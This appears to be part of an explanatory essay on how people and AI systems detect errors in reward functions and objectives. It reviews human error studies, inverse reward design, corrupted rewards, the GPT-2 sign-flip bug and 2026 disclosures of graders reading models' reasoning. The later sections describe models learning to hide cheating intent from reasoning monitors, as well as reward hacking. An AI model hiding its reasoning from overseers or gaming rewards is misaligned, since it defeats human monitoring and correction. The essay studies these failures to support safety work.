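To measure how often people notice their errors, a researcher has to know about the ones they miss. Allwood (1984), in *Error Detection Processes in Statistical Problem Solving*, did this by having 16 people think aloud while solving two statistics problems. According to Alexander's summary, they caught 69% of their errors overall. They caught 87% of execution errors, which are much like slips, but only 52% of errors in choosing a solution method, which are mistakes.

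Allwood also recorded how people caught the errors. They caught 64% of all execution errors but only 23% of method errors through sudden recognition, where they simply saw the error or suspected a particular one. They caught another 22% of execution errors and 26% of method errors through a vaguer suspicion that something looked odd, and 2% and 5% through routine checks. The gap in detection between the two types therefore came mainly from sudden recognition.

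People need to see something odd before they suspect an error, and a wrong number that looks ordinary doesn't give them that clue. In an earlier experiment, Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, reported that people caught 25 of 56 errors, most commonly by noticing that a calculation had given an extreme value.

Rizzo and colleagues ran a larger test in 1987, in which 16 people thought aloud while using a database. In one condition, the task's complexity varied over four sessions. In the other, people looked for a different item each time, but always in the same record. In all, they made 1,277 errors and caught 1,097, or 86%. The table gives the percentages for each type of error, as Alexander reports them.

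| Condition and outcome | Slips and lapses | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying complexity: recognised suddenly | 72% | 42% | 15% |
| Varying complexity: suspicious result | 4% | 35% | 57% |
| Varying complexity: routine check | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Varying complexity: missed | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| Same record: recognised suddenly | 82% | 82% | 29% |
| Same record: suspicious result | 4% | 10% | 37% |
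| Same record: routine check | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Same record: missed | 5% | 6% | 32% |

These results only partly support the common view that mistakes are harder to catch than slips. In the first condition, people missed about the same share of every type of error. Rizzo and colleagues thought that people who were busy planning had little attention left for their own slips. In the second condition, people missed about a third of the knowledge-based mistakes and very few of the other errors.

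People caught the errors in more consistent ways. In both conditions they usually recognised slips and lapses suddenly, while a suspicious result was the most common clue to a knowledge-based mistake. They could watch for strange results as they worked, but someone who writes a reward function may have to wait for a training run to finish, and even then may see only an average score.

### Inspecting someone else's work

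Auditing an AI's objectives is much like inspecting another person's spreadsheet. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. They had to keep working for 45 minutes even if they wanted to finish early (Panko, 2006, *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing*), so they weren't simply rushing. They also overestimated how well they had done.

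The students then met in groups of three, and the groups reported 83% of the errors. They never found a new one at this stage. They only pooled what the members had already found, and one group managed to lose an error. If every error had been equally easy to find and the students had searched independently, pooling should have done better:

$1 - (1 - 0.63)^3 \approx 0.95.$

The shortfall most likely arose because some errors were hard for nearly everyone to notice. Extra inspectors helped most with these errors, but less than a simple calculation from the average would suggest.

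Panko reports that the students found omissions much less often than mechanical and logic errors. If a developer forgets one of ten cost items, the other nine still look fine. Some people had suggested that software could look for a blank row where the missing item should be. Panko replied that this was unlikely to work, because a developer who forgets an item has no reason to leave a row for it.

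But how often people notice an omission depends on what is missing. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) describes a 2004 experiment by Anderson in which 65 people, with several years of spreadsheet experience on average, looked for 15 planted errors. They found 37% of the errors on average. The error they found most often was a formula that left out a variable, which 58% of them noticed, while only 32% found a typing error in the data. Perhaps they could work out from the rest of the formula what ought to be there. A mistyped figure is a simple slip, but the plausible figures around it don't help people work out what it should be.

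A weakness of planted errors is that the person planting them has to think of them first. Aurigemma and Panko therefore used spreadsheets in which students had made their own errors while projecting a company's income. The 44 spreadsheets contained 97 errors. Other students, who each inspected one spreadsheet, found 56% of the errors, including 69% of the execution errors and 48% of the mistakes. People also found execution errors more often than mistakes in Allwood's experiment, but this study had only 16 execution errors. The figures don't show how well people find lapses in particular.

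The researchers also tested two automatic checkers, Excel's own and a product called Spreadsheet Professional. Five students, who already knew where the 97 natural errors were, judged whether each program had usefully flagged each one. Of the 970 judgments, five were positive, or about 0.5%. In an earlier study with planted errors, the best program had scored 84%. One likely reason for the difference is that 81 of the natural errors were mistakes, which Aurigemma and Panko say happen in the developer's head and may leave nothing in the file for a program to find.

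Powell, Baker and Lawson got a very different result when they ran two checking programs on 50 spreadsheets from real organisations and then inspected the remaining formulas themselves. Human inspection accounted for only about 18% of the errors they found, but nobody knows how many they missed. Aurigemma and Panko suspect that there were a lot, because the inspectors spent just over three hours on each spreadsheet and hadn't talked to its author about what it was for, so they had little reference to check it against. But business spreadsheets may simply contain different errors from students' spreadsheets, so the two studies don't settle how useful checking programs are.

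### Errors in the cockpit

Alexander studied aviation incidents, starting with 1,091 reports on commercial passenger flights. She kept 245, leaving out many that didn't explain how anyone had noticed the error. In 224 of these, she could tell who had caught the error. Air traffic control caught 53%, the person who made the error 24%, the other crew member 19%, and other ground staff the rest.

Pilots in these reports caught 14% of their slips, 26% of their lapses and 19% of their mistakes, although the laboratory studies suggest they would catch a larger share of their slips than of their mistakes. The overall pattern of who caught the error did not differ significantly across the three types of error.

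This doesn't show that slips are as hard to notice as mistakes. Pilots file reports largely to gain immunity when a controller has seen them break a rule, so slips they correct at once rarely appear in the reports. Suppose that pilots make 1,000 slips and catch 950 at once, and make 100 mistakes and catch 50 at once. That leaves 50 slips and 50 mistakes, and someone who studied only these couldn't tell that pilots are much better at catching slips. Unreported errors can far outnumber reported ones. In Barker's hospital study, the investigators estimated that about 51,000 medication errors occurred in a year, while the staff had filed 36 reports.

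Public lists of specification gaming leave out both typing errors that writers fix immediately and false beliefs that nobody discovers.

Alexander did find a significant difference when she sorted the errors by type. Pilots caught 12 of their 24 knowledge-based mistakes, which are made while solving new problems, but only 3 of their 29 rule-based ones, which are made while applying familiar rules. This surprised her because earlier research had suggested that knowledge-based mistakes are the hardest to notice. Her explanation is that people who apply a familiar rule feel sure of it and don't check, while people who are improvising are less certain and watch what happens. The numbers are small and the sample is still selective, but the explanation could plausibly apply to writing AI objectives too. An engineer who reuses a reward function that has worked five times may watch the first training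 run less carefully than an engineer who has just invented a new one.

The most useful case for thinking about AI is a pilot who mishears a clearance, the controller's permission to fly at a certain altitude or on a certain course. The pilot sets the altitude they heard, and the instruments show that the aircraft is there. The pilot compares the feedback with the reference correctly, but the reference is wrong. As Alexander observes, the pilot can't detect the error, because their actions match the clearance as they understood it. The controller can detect it because they know both the intended altitude and the actual one. The other pilot heard the same radio call and may also catch the error.

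Noticing an error here depends on what the controller knows, and that could change. Alexander discusses plans to let pilots alter their flight paths without permission. Under these plans, controllers would no longer know what a pilot intended, so they could see where the aircraft was going but not whether that was an error.

### From people to auditors and AI systems

An AI system with a faulty objective is like the pilot, except that here the controller misspoke. In reinforcement learning, the reward is both the robot's feedback and its only standard of success, so a robot that tips out the bin and scores well has no mismatch to detect. To notice the error, a system needs another reference, such as a design note or general knowledge about why people want clean floors. A language model has a lot of this general knowledge, so it may be able to question an instruction when the robot can't.

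An auditor who can't question the writer will have trouble catching slips that look sensible, unless an earlier draft or a comment records what the writer intended. The auditor may be better than the writer at catching mistakes, because a fresh reader can doubt the plan. These conclusions should hold for both human and AI auditors, since they depend on what information the auditor has and not on how a human mind works.

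The percentages are much less likely to apply to AI models. People miss errors partly because their attention wanders and their memory is limited, whereas an AI model can reread a long file many times. The spreadsheet checkers' low score isn't a good forecast for AI models either, because those programs searched for suspicious cells, while a language model can also read the task description and compare the formulas with it. However, copies of the same model probably miss many of the same errors, so asking three copies may help even less than asking three students.

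Researchers can measure this, but they should be careful about planting the errors themselves. The spreadsheet checkers did well on planted errors and badly on natural ones, and an AI auditor might do the same. A better test would use objectives that people got wrong by accident, along with a record made at the time of what they meant to write.

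## What can and cannot be inferred from the objective itself

Any function that assigns a number to each state, or to each state-action pair, is a valid reward function. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which deals with rewards that depend only on outcomes, begins with the set of all functions from outcomes to real numbers. This set includes one function that rewards the cleaning robot for each item it puts in the bin and another that rewards it for each item it throws on the floor. Someone who sees only the numbers can't tell which of the two the owner wanted.

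To detect an error, an observer therefore needs a second source of information to compare with the objective, such as a comment in the file, a test, a demonstration of the task, or general knowledge of what people want. This overlap between sources is called redundancy. It helps only if the second source could differ from the objective when the objective is wrong.

### Contradictions and common knowledge

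Computer scientists have used redundancy to find errors in ordinary programs without knowing what the programs should do. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, by Engler, Chen and colleagues, compares this to cross-checking witnesses. If two witnesses contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows the truth. For example, one piece of Linux code checks whether a pointer leads nowhere and, only if it does, uses the pointer anyway. When there is no contradiction, the method counts cases. If programmers release a certain lock after 999 of the 1,000 times they take it, the one exception is probably an error. Engler and colleagues found hundreds of errors in Linux and OpenBSD this way.

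An auditor can do the same with a reward function. If a comment reads "subtract 1 for each item that leaves the bin" and the line below it adds 1, then either the comment or the code is wrong. The auditor can't tell which, because the owner may have changed their mind and updated only the code. Counting is less useful here, since most reward functions are too short to contain many similar lines. Engler and colleagues also assume that the programmer wants safe code, which hardly anyone would dispute. It is harder to find such an uncontroversial assumption about what the writer of a reward function wants.

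For some tasks, though, general knowledge is enough to spot an error in the objective. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could estimate how the reward function would score a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and how it would score a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score.

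Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked would score just as well. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point is where

$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrives}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crashes}).$

Suppose a reward function gives 100 points for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing halfway. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected reward when the probability of arriving, $p$, is one third, which means two crashes for every successful trip. If a full trip is 10 kilometres, that is one crash every 10 kilometres. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine was for a racing video game, so judging it by real-world standards would be unfair.

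A designer might reply that a heavy penalty for crashes would teach an untrained agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. Their check can show that a reward function doesn't fit its purpose, but not whether the designer mistyped a penalty, copied it from elsewhere or misjudged it. Only one of the ten publications fully described the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions for ending an episode. The researchers got the missing details for the other nine by writing to the authors, an option many auditors don't have.

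### A flipped sign and a sincere mistake

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strongly a second source counts against an objective. Suppose the reward function for a company's text generator rewards negative text, as happened to the developers who accidentally flipped a sign. Suppose also that 1 writer in 10,000 wants negative text and 1 in 100 flips the sign by accident.

Out of a million writers, 999,900 want positive text, and 9,999 of these flip the sign and reward negative text instead. The other 100 want negative text, and 99 of them write the reward correctly. So among the writers whose files reward negative text, 9,999 made an error and 99 didn't, a ratio of 101 to 1.

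The same calculation can be written in terms of odds:

$\frac{P(\text{error} \mid \text{file})}{P(\text{no error} \mid \text{file})} = \frac{P(\text{error})}{P(\text{no error})} \times \frac{P(\text{file} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{file} \mid \text{no error})}$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, here 1 to 99. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the file is with an error than without one, here 9,999. Multiplying the two gives odds of 101 to 1. A trace of an error is any evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1.

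The second source in this example, the knowledge that few people want negative text, depends on the project. If the company were collecting hostile messages to train a filter, perhaps 1 writer in 10 would want negative text, and the odds would be 11 to 1 that the same file is correct. An AI system that corrected the sign without knowing about the filter would probably break a correct reward function.

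Now suppose that a writer rewards negative text on purpose. The company wants to sell more kitchen appliances, and the writer believes that shoppers trust descriptions that dwell on a product's faults. The comment, the design note and the tests all specify negative text. If the belief is false, the writer has made a knowledge-based mistake. But the writer would have produced the same documents if the belief were true, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An auditor who thought there was a 30% chance that the belief was false should still think so after reading everything. Ten more documents from the same writer would not change that estimate.

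An auditor who finds a design note specifying negative text can treat a flipped sign as much less likely. Such documents show that the objective matches the writer's intention, but not that the intention serves the company's purpose.

In practice the ratio may not be exactly 1. If the design note reports a sales trial, the auditor learns about shoppers as well as about the writer. The auditor may also know enough about shoppers to start at 90% instead of 30%. An observer can therefore suspect a sincere mistake, but only on grounds from outside the writer's own beliefs.

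### Inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) turned this kind of reasoning into a method a robot can use. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about the true reward, which is what the designer wants. The designer wrote that reward for the development environment, the setting where they expected the robot to work.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She develops the reward in an environment with only dirt and grass. Later the robot encounters lava, which her reward doesn't penalise. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it.

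The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the development environment. If $\tilde r$ is the written reward and $r^*$ is the true one, then

$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, G^*(\tilde r)\big).$

Here $G^*(\tilde r)$ is the average return, measured by the true reward, that a robot would get in the development environment if it followed the written reward. The number $\beta$ represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. When $\beta$ is 0, the designer picks a reward at random. When $\beta$ is 1, a reward that leads to a true return of 9 is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to be picked as one that leads to 7.

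The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the possible true rewards from the written one. The exact calculation is too slow, because the robot would have to work out how it would behave under every reward Alice might have written. In one approximation, the robot treats the behaviour her reward produces in development as if Alice had demonstrated it. The larger $\beta$ is, the more demonstrations it assumes.

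Suppose a patch of lava could be worth −10, 0 or +10 points to Alice. There was no lava during development, so all three values would have led to the same behaviour, and the written reward is not evidence for any one of them over the others. The robot can now go straight across one patch of lava, earning 8 points plus whatever the lava is worth, or take a detour for 6 points. If the three values are equally likely, the lava is worth 0 on average, and a robot that maximises the average goes straight across. To avoid the lava, the robot also has to be cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it plan for the worst case, which is −2 points for crossing the lava and 6 for the detour.

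*Inverse Reward Design* tested its method in small simulated worlds with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. In one version, the robot had two sensors that had always agreed in training, but in the test one of them mistook lava for the target. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. In the simple versions, robots that used inverse reward design reliably avoided the lava. They also did better than literal robots when nothing in their input directly identified lava. All the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the three familiar types of terrain. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. For the robots that used inverse reward design, the sorting made it harder to infer which rewards fitted the behaviour in training and how uncertain to be about them. Alice was simulated too, so the experiments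 don't show how well the method copes with the errors real designers make.

### Which errors inverse reward design covers

The method can handle any type of error that made no difference during development. Alice may have planned a penalty for lava and forgotten to include it (a lapse), never thought of lava (a knowledge-based mistake), or typed a plus in front of the penalty (a slip). In all three cases, the robot would have behaved the same way during development, so it has the same reason to distrust what the reward implies about lava.

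Errors that did affect the robot's behaviour during development are harder to handle. Suppose Alice flips the sign on the target, so that the robot avoids it. If reaching the target is worth 10 to her and avoiding it −10, then with $\beta = 1$ she is only $e^{-20}$ times as likely to write the flipped reward as the correct one, or about two in a billion. The robot would infer that Alice is far more likely to want the target avoided than to have made a mistake, even if only 1 designer in 10,000 would want that.

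The model makes bad slips very rare because it assumes that designers avoid rewards with bad results. This is reasonable if Alice tests the reward and watches what the robot does, but not if she starts a long training run without watching it. Lowering $\beta$ to about 0.23 would make the flipped sign about 1% as likely as the correct one. But then a reward that lost Alice 2 points in development would be 63% as likely as the best one, so the robot would also have to doubt many of her good choices.

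The method also fails when Alice wants the wrong thing. If she likes what the robot does because she misunderstands what her customers need, her reward is good evidence of her intention, and the robot will infer an intention that contains the mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes independent errors, and they leave systematic ones for future work. They add that the robot has to consider the true reward, or something close to it, among the possibilities. They also note that a cautious robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. They expect the robot will need to ask the designer questions.

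Later methods use more sources of information about the true reward. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method treats these as independent observations of one true reward. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers two sources that conflict, which implies that the robot has a wrong model of at least one of them. Its algorithm then considers a wider range of rewards, which leaves the robot less certain about what to do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a written reward and asks people to compare the resulting behaviour with that of a reference policy. It then changes the reward only where the written version had wrongly given a high score. These methods can't find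 a false belief that affects every source in the same way, as might happen if one person wrote all the rewards and made all the comparisons.

The same problem occurs with plain-English instructions. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a prompt as a "lossy projection" of what the user has in mind. The prompt leaves out some requirements, things the user took for granted, and options they had already rejected. A language model can recover some of this by considering what else the user could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare inverse reward design to the way people understand speech. Someone who hears that some apples are red will usually conclude that not all are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". But a model can't infer from the prompt that the user rejected an option last month for a reason nobody wrote down.

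### Corrupted rewards and independent evidence

Inverse reward design relies on the written reward being a good guide in the development environment. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, examined what an agent can learn if the reward might be wrong anywhere. In each state $s$ there is a true reward $\dot R(s)$, but the agent sees only

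$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)),$

where $C_s$ is a corruption function that can change the reward in any way. It can represent a programming error, a badly chosen reward or a broken sensor. In one example, a household robot receives the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because its reward sensor short-circuits there.

The paper's main negative result is a "no free lunch" theorem. If every true reward and every corruption is possible, no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst possible agent. Regret is the amount of true reward an agent misses compared with an agent that knew the truth. The proof assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every possible world, there is a mirror world where the true reward in each state is $1 - \dot R(s)$ instead of $\dot R(s)$, and the corruption differs so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent can't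 tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns 80 points of true reward over 100 steps in one world, it earns 20 in the other. The robot could leave the shower and bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the reward for cakes is the corrupted one.

Assuming that only a few states have corrupted rewards doesn't guarantee that an agent will perform well. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases with at most two corrupted states in which agents still did almost as badly as possible, even when they treated the observed reward only as evidence of the true reward. With 100 risky states, an agent could lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 point per step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent sees a state's reward only when it is in that state, so it has no independent way to check whether that reward is corrupted.

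The problem becomes solvable if the agent can learn about a state from elsewhere, for example by asking someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. Suppose there are two states, the agent gets information about both states in each one, and at most one state gives false information. If the agent is told in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, it can be sure this is right, because otherwise both states would have given false information. An agent that sees only the reward for its current state would still have three possibilities to consider.

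If at most $q$ states give false information, the agent can learn the true reward of any state it can observe from more than $2q$ states. When $q$ is 2, observations from five states are enough, because at least three are correct and therefore agree. One observation is enough if it comes from a state that the agent knows to be safe, such as the laboratory where its developers built it.

An auditor can apply the same reasoning to a comment, a design note and a test suite. If at most one of them contains an error, the other two will agree on the right answer. This works well for typing errors, because a writer is unlikely to make the same one in three places. But a false belief can put the same error in all three, so that they agree on the wrong answer. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where everything is corrupted consistently.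 A small customer survey may therefore be more useful to the auditor than a long design document.

An agent can also limit the damage from an error in its reward function without locating or correcting the error. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that chooses at random among states with high observed rewards instead of going to the state with the highest. If high rewards are common and at most 0.1% of states are corrupted, the agent loses no more than about 0.06 points per step on average.

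### Why behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences

An AI system can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from people's behaviour instead of relying on what they write. However, different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses this ambiguity in detail. Some of it is harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change the best course of action. Observing people in more environments can remove other ambiguities, such as how much they dislike lava.

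Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified an ambiguity in inferring preferences from behaviour that more observation does not necessarily remove. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. The observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce that behaviour anyway.

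Suppose the robot's owner picks up litter every evening. The owner may want a clean floor and be acting sensibly, may want a dirty floor and always do the opposite of what would achieve it, or may have no preference and act from habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, every evening and in every house.

Preferring simple explanations may not rule out the last two, even though they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite only requires putting a minus sign in front of each, which adds very little length. The explanation with no preferences may be even shorter than the sensible one, because a realistic account of a person has to describe their biases in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what they will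 pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This second claim is a conjecture, and both claims depend on measuring length in a reasonable programming language.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Humans share many of these assumptions, which is why they often agree about each other's motives. The flipped-sign calculation relied on one of them, that few writers want negative text. A language model has probably picked up many such assumptions from human writing, so the theorem doesn't prevent it from making good guesses about people.

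The result explains why an auditor can't always learn more by collecting more of a writer's work. If a writer has rewarded long answers in six projects, the writer may value long answers for their own sake, or may wrongly believe that users like them. A seventh project with the same reward would fit both explanations equally well.

### When the model of the human is wrong

All these inferences depend on a model of the human, which includes assumptions such as the 1-in-100 rate of flipped signs. If the real rate were 1 in 1,000, the odds of an error in the objective would fall from 101 to 1 to about 10 to 1. An error would still be much more likely than not, so the conclusion holds even if the assumed rate is ten times too high. Other inferences may be more sensitive to mistakes in the model.

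In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how errors in the assumed model of a person affect the reward inferred from that person's demonstrations. They proved that in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering by any angle, the assumed model can be arbitrarily close to the person's real behaviour in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred reward's parameters can be more than half the largest value possible. However, to construct such a case, they had to change the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

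They also found conditions that limit the damage. If $\theta^*$ stands for the true parameters of the reward and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, then on average

$\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c} \times (\text{error in the human model}).$

The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the situations the person encounters. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If $c$ is 1 and the error in the human model is 0.02, the average squared error in the parameters is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.2.

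The bound requires that the data identify one true reward, so it doesn't cover the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described. It also requires strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the parameters, must curve downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, $c$. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't reverse that effect. Many natural biases seem to satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

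Hong and colleagues tested these ideas in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The simulated demonstrators had faults such as short-sightedness or a false belief about how the world works. They also collected demonstrations from ten people, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed these people were experts would tend to infer the wrong position for the landing pad. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as the researchers made their model of the players more realistic. These were fairly easy tests, because the observer knew the form of the reward and had only one number to infer.

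A model can also be wrong about which options a person had. Suppose the robot's owner leaves toys on the table because the toy box is locked. If the robot assumes the box was open, it may infer that the owner likes toys on the table. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies errors of this kind and finds that their effects vary a lot, and that some neither help nor hurt on average. Skalse and Abate note that these errors can be catastrophic in some cases.

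Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions don't hold could unknowingly make a terrible inference. In their Lunar Lander experiment, the researchers knew where the landing pad was, so they could measure how far the players' behaviour misled the observer. An auditor of written objectives rarely has such information. To make the same measurement, the auditor would need earlier objectives by the same writer and reliable evidence of what each one should have been.

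## Slips: the objective says something the writer did not mean

For a few slips, there is good evidence of what the writer meant. Krakovna's public list includes one from OpenAI in 2019, involving a text generator whose developers explained that a change to their code had flipped a sign.

### A reward with the wrong sign

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a chosen style, such as a cheerful one. Labellers picked the best of four continuations of each passage. The researchers trained a reward model, $r$, on these choices and then used reinforcement learning to make GPT-2 write text that scored highly.

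A model that cares only about $r$ soon writes nonsense that happens to score well. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the original GPT-2. For a passage $x$ and a continuation $y$, the full reward was

$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training writes $y$, $\rho$ is the probability that the original model writes it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is large when the model in training is likely to write a continuation that the original would almost never write. The average of the logarithm over the outputs of the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, so researchers call this a KL penalty. The labellers judged only the style, and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

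Then, while refactoring some code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. GPT-2 began to optimise for negative sentiment in natural English. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so with the sign flipped, such text received the highest reward. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

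Ziegler and colleagues write that flipping the reward would usually have produced incoherent text. Their account is short, but it makes sense if one flip applied to all of $R$ and the other to the penalty inside it. The table shows the effect with invented scores.

| Continuation | $r$ | Penalty | Correct reward: $r$ − penalty | Whole reward flipped: −($r$ − penalty) | Penalty flipped too: −($r$ + penalty) |
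|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Obscene sentence | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |

With the correct reward, the cheerful sentence scores highest. When the whole reward has the wrong sign, the model is rewarded for being unlike the original GPT-2, so gibberish scores highest and the error is obvious from the output. The second flip restores the penalty, so gibberish scores poorly and the obscene sentence scores highest. The same would happen if a programmer flipped only the sign of $r$. A wrong sign therefore produces gibberish only if it also disables the part of the objective that keeps the text readable.

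### Who could have noticed sooner

The old code is an excellent reference for checking a refactor. If the team had scored the same ten passages with both versions, every passage would have received two different scores when they should have matched. This test can be run without knowing what the objective is for. Reading the new code is less reliable, because training code contains many deliberate minus signs. Many optimisers minimise a quantity, so a programmer who wants a high reward has to put a minus sign in front of it.

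GPT-2 received only the reward, but the labellers could have noticed the error. In some of the experiments, the team collected ratings throughout training, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that a rating usually came back about 30 minutes after a sample was generated. A labeller who saw one obscene continuation after another, and whose instructions ranked such text at the bottom, had enough information to tell that something was wrong. But the labellers had no way to stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggest something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt the production line.

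A program could also have stopped the training while everyone slept. To track progress in these experiments, the researchers mixed two continuations from the new model with two from the original and recorded which the labellers preferred. A new model no better than the original would win about half the time, and one that wrote only obscenities would almost never win, so an automatic alarm on the win rate would have detected the problem.

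### Graders that read the private reasoning

The sign flip produced output that nobody could mistake for success. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed errors that were much harder to see.

Current language models usually write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs that a model plans to cheat. If a grader also reads the reasoning and marks down any mention of cheating, the model may learn to stop mentioning it and cheat anyway. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI researchers who found that training directly on the reasoning could make a model hide its intent, and who recommended against applying strong pressure to the reasoning. In the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic (2025) said it continued to refrain from such training.

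Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed the exception. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a "technical error" gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes came from three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score responses by how much people would like them. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

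OpenAI found similar errors in its own training after it built an automated system to detect them and checked past runs. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, reviewed a draft of OpenAI's disclosure. According to its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the graders that saw the reasoning scored 1.5% of the training episodes.

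The disclosures don't establish whether these errors were slips, lapses or mistakes, since each could have produced the same code. An engineer may have meant to pass only the answer to the grader but typed the name of the variable that held the whole transcript, which would be a slip. An engineer may instead have planned to strip out the reasoning and forgotten, which would be a lapse. If the engineer reused a grader written for models that didn't reason first, or had never heard of the policy, the error would be a mistake.

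Whatever its type, this counts as an error only because there was a policy that graders should not see the reasoning. The code ran, the scores looked normal, and many graders have good reasons to read everything a system produces. There was no such policy for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, whose reasoning was also open to graders. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* attributes the exposure to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid it. An auditor could have established that those graders saw the reasoning, but not that anyone had intended otherwise.

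The policy is also unusually easy to check, because a program can search the grader's input for text that should not be there. OpenAI could therefore automate the search and apply it to finished runs.

### How hard the exposed reasoning was to find

Redwood's main criticism of Anthropic is that this was at least its second independent accident of this kind. An earlier technical error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in far fewer episodes, near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process then. It estimates that someone could have found the larger error in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable check on new training environments would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

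One of its proposals is to read 100 random examples of exactly what the graders receive. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that all 100 examples are clean is

$0.92^{100} \approx 0.0002.$

The smaller error affected fewer than 1 sample in 10,000, so reading 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of finding an affected one. Redwood therefore also suggests changing the reasoning in many episodes while keeping everything else the same, to see whether the score changes. Readers also have to know what to look for, because someone who hasn't heard of the policy could read all 100 samples and find nothing odd about a grader being given a full transcript.

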